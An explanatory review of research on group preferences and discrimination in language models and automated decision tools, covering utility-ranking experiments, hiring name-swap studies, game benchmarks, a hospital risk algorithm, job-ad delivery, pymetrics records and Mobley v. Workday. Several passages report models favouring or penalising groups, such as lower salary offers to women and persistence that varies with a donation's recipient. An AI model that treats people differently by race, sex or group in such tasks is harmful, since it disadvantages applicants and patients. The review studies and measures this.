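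Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes, including one death averted in each of seven world regions. The overall ranking changed little between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, mostly because every model puts saving a life above gaining money and gaining money above debt. The ranking of outcomes involving human life was less stable. Between the two settings whose rankings differed most, the correlation averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.42 for a Qwen model to 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was therefore consistent about whose lives it favoured, although it was the most sensitive of the five models to the task overall.

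The size of the trade-offs changed more between settings than their order did. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. This ratio divides one utility by another after setting "no change" to zero. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate, it doesn't measure how many lives of one kind the model would give up for another. We can't tell from this finding how far the ten-to-one figure would move, but it is a reason to distrust any figure from a single setting.

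Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about surveys of models' values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's apparent agreement with a culture comes from the model or the survey's design, and reported significant limitations in current methods. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones. The hiring assistant writes paragraphs of advice, so its one-letter answers may be a poor predictor of what employers will read.

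### What a consistent preference would look like

Suppose a tester asks in five different settings whether a model would rather fund a clinic in Japan or an identical one in the US. One model chooses Japan in 82%, 76%, 85%, 79% and 81% of its answers. Another chooses Japan in 82%, 35%, 61%, 44% and 33%. A tester who used only the first setting would report the same preference for both. Across all five, the first model averages 81% and the second 51%, and only the first model's results give us grounds to predict what it will choose in a sixth.

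A preference should be stable when the same choice is repeated, but it should also respond sensibly when the choice changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step has more of whatever makes the outcome desirable. A ladder could run from a treatment that eases symptoms to one that cures the disease. If a model picks the first treatment over some alternative half the time, it should pick the cure over the same alternative at least as often. They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives and presented each choice 20 times.

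A ladder passed against an alternative only if the model's rate of choosing it never fell from one step to the next. The pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every version did better when it reasoned before answering. The largest model did worse than the middle one, which counts against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale, though the comparison covers only three sizes from one family.

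A ladder that otherwise rises steadily fails the test if it drops by just one answer out of 20, but a flat line passes. A model that always picked the alternative, whatever the treatment did, would therefore pass on every ladder, so Ajayi and colleagues also measured the overall trend. They kept only ladders whose steps another language model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order, so confusing ladders probably don't explain most of the failures.

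A model with an intrinsic group preference would have to favour the same group across tasks and whichever group was listed first, and the strength of its favouritism would have to change consistently with the stakes. For example, if it gave up a good clinic in the US for a mediocre one in Japan, it should also give up a mediocre US clinic for the same Japanese one.

This standard is open to the objection that instability across tasks doesn't prove a model has no group preference. People's choices also depend on the occasion, and a journalist who picks one country for a news story and another for a holiday may still have preferences. A model that writes a video script in the user's voice may choose what it expects the user to like. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their results don't distinguish a change in the model's own preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.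 Either way, a tester can't use answers from one task to say how the model will treat people in another, and this limit is mostly what an employer needs to know about.

### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model prefers some outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice experiment with seven models, asking about saving people of different nationalities and religions, as well as about animals and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 93% of new choices between countries and 99% of those between religions. This replicates, in models more recent than GPT-4o, the finding that models give orderly answers to such questions.

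They then told each model that its writing was for a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

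Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Entries were no better when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated outcome. The models could have written better, because their entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make an effort. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. So the models did respond to what the sponsor would do, but their own rankings of the outcomes made no difference.

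The result is good evidence against reading the rankings as desires in the ordinary sense, but weaker evidence about discrimination. A conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another might translate equally well for both and still give all her own money to the first. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks. A hiring assistant's job is much closer to advising on who should receive something than to writing good prose.

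In contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on effort in which models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. The researchers capped runs at 300 turns to limit costs. This cut short 12.5% of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in the conditions where the models were most persistent, so the true differences for that model could be larger than the reported averages suggest. Persistence may be a better measure of effort than writing quality, because a model has one chance to show effort in an essay but repeatedly decides whether to continue in a long task.

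This is closer to a test of intrinsic preference, because the model spends extra turns on a favoured recipient. Those turns cost the developer money, but nobody has shown that the model gives up anything it values by using them. A stricter test would give the model a limited number of turns and another goal to spend them on, and check whether it would sacrifice part of that goal for one recipient but not for another.

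### Hiring and pay

Tests of hiring decisions use a method from research on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names to see whether race affected an applicant's chances. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used the method to test whether a candidate's sex affected the decisions of seven models. They put common men's and women's names on 120 real résumés. In a second set, they used neutral names followed by pronouns such as "she/her". They asked the models separately how qualified the candidate was, whether they would hire the candidate, and what salary they would offer.

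The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and usually rated her as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The widest gap was in consulting, where Mistral, prompted to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Averaged over all industries, the gap was less than three cents. The paper draws on a 2024 master's thesis, and the models, which include LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so the figures are poor evidence about current assistants.

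The models favoured women in hiring but offered them lower pay, so a general preference for women does not explain both results. The two questions may draw on different things the models have learned. A question about salary resembles a request to predict what someone earns, and women earn less in most of the text that models learn from. A question about whom to hire is more like the cases developers have in mind when they train a model not to discriminate. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcompensate when they seem at risk of giving a biased answer.

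On this explanation, the pay gap is statistical discrimination, in which the model uses sex to predict market pay. A tester could check this by adding the firm's salary scale to the prompt and seeing whether the gap closes.

Studies also disagree about race. Bone and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 disadvantaged Black applicants and that post-training almost removed this bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested Gemma 3 and other released models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, with more detailed prompts. They added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and instructions such as to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details led to differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Every bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones or women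 over men.

Instructing a model to be more selective can reveal a preference it already had. Suppose a model's ratings of candidates are normally distributed within each group, and it gives one group a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations. If it is lenient enough to interview 99% of the other group, it interviews 99.6% of the favoured one, a difference few testers would notice. If it interviews only the top 10% of the other group, it interviews 16% of the favoured one. The same bonus has a larger effect in the second case because many more candidates are close enough to the cutoff for it to change the decision.

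Selectivity can change the size of a gap in this way, but it can't turn a penalty into an advantage. Something in the prompt must also change how the model uses the group mark. A page about company culture may mention diversity, which could lead the model to treat a candidate's background as a qualification. Karvonen and Marks found a gap in the same direction with different kinds of detail, so a single phrase is unlikely to be the whole cause. Their tests also used different profiles, names and forms of decision from those of Bone and colleagues, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

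Asking a model to be fair did not reliably reduce bias in either of the two studies of prompts. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither appealing to diversity nor asking for reasons consistently reduced the gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias, which earlier studies had suggested could remove it, stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details.

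Neutral wording also does not show that a decision was neutral. A model can cite "lack of fit" whether or not an applicant's name affected its decision to reject them, just as GPT-4o can deny valuing one nationality above another while its choices imply that it does. The swap avoids this problem because it compares only the decisions.

Karvonen and Marks also used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions in a network's internal activity that represent race and sex, and neutralised them while the model assessed candidates. The gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, with little loss of general performance. A gap in a name-swap test could come from the rarity of a name rather than the race it suggests, but removing a representation of race should not have closed a gap caused by rarity. The edit might still have removed other things that the model associates with race,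 such as a guess about someone's schooling, so the result is stronger evidence of group-sensitive choice than of intrinsic preference.

An employer's test therefore has to use the firm's own prompt, model and vacancies. The model may have no underlying preference for or against women that would show up in a general audit and predict the firm's results. It has learned many associations with each group, and the task influences which of them affect the answer.

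### Bargains and contests in games

Games let a tester change the task while holding the stakes fixed. *FAIRGAMER* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play characters in video games. In one task, the model offered a discount to another character. In a second, it divided 100 action points among team members, and in a third it chose whether to cooperate with another character, raid it or stay neutral. *FAIRGAMER* varied the characters' race, age, nationality and occupation, using both real groups and invented ones such as wizards. The rules specify no differences in ability, so any consistent difference in treatment is group-sensitive.

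They summarised the results with a fairness score,

1 / (1 + log(1 + s))

where s is the spread of a model's decisions across characters, divided by their average size. A model that treats everyone identically scores 100%. When the models divided points among races, they scored between 91% and 95%. When they chose whether to raid characters of other races, they scored between 64% and 75%. Shi and colleagues conclude that competition amplifies bias.

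Part of this difference may be chance. The researchers asked for each decision ten times, and a model that picks at random among three options will not produce the same mix of choices for every character. Such a model would score about 73% with no bias, which is close to the scores of the three most even-handed models in the race contest. Chance affects the scores for dividing points less because the model names an amount each time.

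The score also measures how much the decisions vary, not whom they favour, so two models could both score 70% while raiding opposite groups. The researchers gave the model's own character a race or nationality too, so the score also reflects changes in how the model plays that character. A model that portrays a barbarian as more aggressive than a bard would lose points even if it treated every opponent alike. The benchmark can therefore suggest where to look for group-sensitive choices, but finding out which group loses requires examining the decisions themselves.

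### Human and machine authors

Language models may also favour language models over people, a preference that earlier research on prejudice had no reason to consider. Laurito and colleagues (2025) reported in PNAS that models favour text written by language models over text written by people. If assistants screen applications, this could disadvantage applicants who write their own letters.

The finding has a simpler explanation than a preference for machine authors. Machine-written text has a recognisable style, with few errors and an orderly structure, and a model may favour that style without identifying who wrote the text. Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue common tokens, which would have a similar effect because language models tend to choose likely words. If this explanation is right, models would favour human writing in the same style just as much.

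Swapping author labels could distinguish a preference for a group from a preference for a style. The tester would show a model the same letter twice, attributing it once to a person and once to a language model. If the model's choice changed with the label, its preference would be group-sensitive. If the choice depended on the wording regardless of the label, the model would be rewarding style, and human writers would suffer an unequal outcome even though the model was not responding to the fact that they were human. A comparison of texts that differ in both author and style can show only the unequal outcome. A human applicant could lose the job in either case, but the employer could use the distinction to judge whether hiding the author's identity might help.

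### "We are" and "they are"

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested 56 models for a preference for one's own group. Each model wrote sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and another program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among base models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human text from four large collections used for training, the figures were 68% and 69%. Models trained to follow instructions showed weaker biases.

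The words "we" and "they" do not name any group in this test, so it doesn't show even a group-sensitive choice about people. Businesses and clubs often write "We are" to describe themselves favourably, and a model that predicts text will do the same without belonging to any group. The later identity experiment in *Persona Setting Pitfall* came closer to testing group loyalty.

The 2023 experiment gives better evidence of where the pattern comes from. Further training on partisan Twitter posts raised the extra odds of a negative sentence after "They are" from 82% to 550%. The researchers then removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from Republican or Democratic posts and trained a small model, GPT-2, on the rest. This left its biases about as low as before the partisan training, or lower. Removing only one kind of sentence reduced the biases less. The researchers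 also found both biases in real conversations with chatbots, in what the models wrote and in what the users wrote.

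## Records from systems in use

Most of the tests of released models used imaginary applicants and patients, but records from hospitals, advertising platforms and employers concern real people, sometimes millions of them. Many of the systems behind these records are simpler than a language model. They predict a number, such as a patient's future costs, and use it to decide who gets something. That number is usually a proxy for what the system's owner wants, which is harder to measure.

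### Predicting cost in place of illness

US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the inputs, scores and training target of one widely used tool, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients it had scored at a large academic hospital.

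The tool used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not their race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were also more severe.

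Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But costs measure the care people receive, which can differ from the care they need. Black patients had higher costs than white patients overall because they were sicker, but their costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If two patients have the same four conditions but one can seldom get time off work to see a specialist, her bills will be lower and the tool will rank her as less in need. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as possible reasons for the lower spending.

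To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model, so a hospital that cared only about its budget would have some reason to keep cost as the target.

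In a separate simulation, the researchers started with the patients whom the original tool had selected automatically. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how far the tool was from ranking patients by illness, but it overstates what a better tool could achieve, because the simulation used health records from the year the tool was meant to predict.

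The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

These results can be explained without a group preference. Changing a patient's recorded race would not change the score, so the tool would pass that counterfactual swap while still producing an unequal outcome across a hospital. A preference may still have had an effect earlier. If some doctors gave Black patients less treatment because of their race, they lowered those patients' costs and therefore their later scores. A reward model can absorb its readers' preferences in a similar way, but here the preference would have reached the tool through bills that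 nobody meant as judgements of the patients.

### Who sees a job advertisement

An advertising platform holds an auction each time it can show a user an advertisement. The winner depends on how much each advertiser will pay and how relevant the platform predicts each advertisement will be to that user. Either factor can make a job advertisement reach more men than women.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic bias?*, found that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, although it was meant to reach both equally. As Ali, Korolova and colleagues note in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that many advertisers compete for the attention of younger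 women, which makes it more expensive to show them an advertisement.

If an ad costs 1 cent to show to a man and 2 cents to show to a woman, a $10 budget buys 1,000 views by men or 500 by women. A system that maximizes views will choose men, but it would choose women if the prices were reversed. An agent with an intrinsic preference for men would keep choosing them for at least some time after showing them ads became more expensive.

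Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation on Facebook by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. We would expect this if an advertiser with little money loses the auctions for more expensive users.

In one study, price doesn't explain why Facebook advertisements for different jobs reached different audiences. The researchers advertised 11 types of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so every advertisement faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. The researchers estimated race from public voter records because Facebook didn't report it to advertisers. Housing advertisements also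 reached different audiences. The estimated white share was 27% for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses to buy.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was only responding to the people who clicked. They took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was about 58% male for the hidden masculine pictures and 44% male for the feminine ones. Users couldn't have caused this difference by reacting to the pictures, so the platform's software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

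The researchers couldn't see how the advertising system made these predictions. It may have used each person's sex directly, or interests and past behaviour that differ between men and women. Changing only the sex recorded in users' profiles could show whether it used sex directly. Even if it did, statistical discrimination would be a better explanation than a liking for men, since the same system sent lumber jobs to men and cashier jobs to women. A woman who wants to work in a lumber yard still misses the advertisement, and neither she nor the employer is likely to find out.

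These results come from the researchers' own advertisements in 2019, so we can't infer from them how large the skew is for job advertisements in general or how the platform works now. Around that time, Facebook agreed in a legal settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age or sex. Ali and colleagues point out that this restriction doesn't address delivery. It may give delivery more influence, because a broader target audience leaves the platform more people to choose from. They suggest showing such advertisements to a random sample of the target audience, or requiring the delivery system to meet a fairness condition.

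Facebook's parent company, Meta, took the second approach when it settled a housing case with the US Justice Department in 2022. It agreed to build a system that would bring the mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. This kind of correction can reduce a skew whether price or predicted relevance caused it, because it adjusts the resulting audience.

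### Recommendations to real employers

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had learned to do this from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The target again explains the result, since a program that learns to pick people like past applicants may treat signs of being a woman as a disadvantage.

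*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on much broader evidence than a single abandoned tool, which can't show how common such problems are. The Stanford-led team obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records come from real applications, rather than the invented profiles researchers use in name-swap tests, and cover 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

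Pymetrics used online games to measure applicants' traits, such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The model therefore scored applicants on how closely they resembled current staff, as a proxy for being good at the job.

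The results for applicants who stated their race were:

| Group | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 47.5% |

The records don't include the employers' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for people to review. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the figures may not represent all applicants.

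As a rule of thumb, US regulators consider a selection procedure to have an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. The overall rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the combined figures pass.

However, combining jobs can hide large gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for the first job recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones, and the model for the second does the reverse. Each group gets 100 recommendations in total, but the recommendations for each job fail the four-fifths test.

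Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that, of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have been recommended. These counts leave out applicants who didn't state their race and positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so the true numbers are probably higher.

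Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, claims that these tools "increase racial bias". The study doesn't establish an increase, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software. Human recruiters might have produced smaller or larger gaps.

The cause of the gaps is also unclear. The games contained no names or other explicit signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model. The groups may have played differently for reasons unrelated to the job, or the employees whom the models learned from may have come mostly from one group. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, so they could not tell whether a model was picking up a difference relevant to the job.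 They also could not tell from the records whether a model valued race for its own sake. A counterfactual swap would not have settled this, because the models received no group label to change.

When employers use the same supplier, an applicant rejected for one position can also become more likely to be rejected for others. Among real job seekers who applied for ten positions, pymetrics' models rejected 4% from all ten, more than we would expect if the decisions had been independent. Bone and colleagues found a similar tendency to agree among post-trained language models, but their applicants were artificial.

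### Mobley v. Workday

In the US, someone who loses a job opportunity because of an automated screening tool may be able to sue without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. The most prominent test of this is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening system had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but allowed other claims to continue.

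The remaining claims rely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, a lawyer says that the plaintiffs don't necessarily have to prove intentional discrimination. They are trying to show that the tools produce statistically significant adverse outcomes for protected groups.

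The plaintiffs could therefore win even if the court accepted the popular argument that software has no emotions, motives or dislike of anyone. But statistics alone don't settle a case. Bommasani and colleagues explain that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation without making the employer's conduct illegal. Another question is whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need.

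The theory's future is uncertain because President Trump issued an executive order against it in 2025. Lawyers at Duane Morris say the order applies to actions by the federal employment regulator, and note that private plaintiffs still use the theory.

Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro that its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out discrimination, since the health-care tool didn't use race either. One claim against Workday is that its software filters people out by indirect signs, such as gaps in employment history, which could disadvantage people who have been ill. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed a disability claim of this kind to proceed, along with claims under California law. She rejected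 one plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

The plaintiffs have since asked to represent everyone whom the tools screened. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, which she had provisionally allowed in May 2025. She is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

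In these filings, Workday mostly disputes what the records can prove. It says that employers make the decisions, that each employer chooses and configures its own features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people in the age claim. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.

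Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the software for every rejection. But employers that used the features could still have rejected older applicants more often because of them. Testing this would require knowing applicants' ages and comparing the rejection rates of similar older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.
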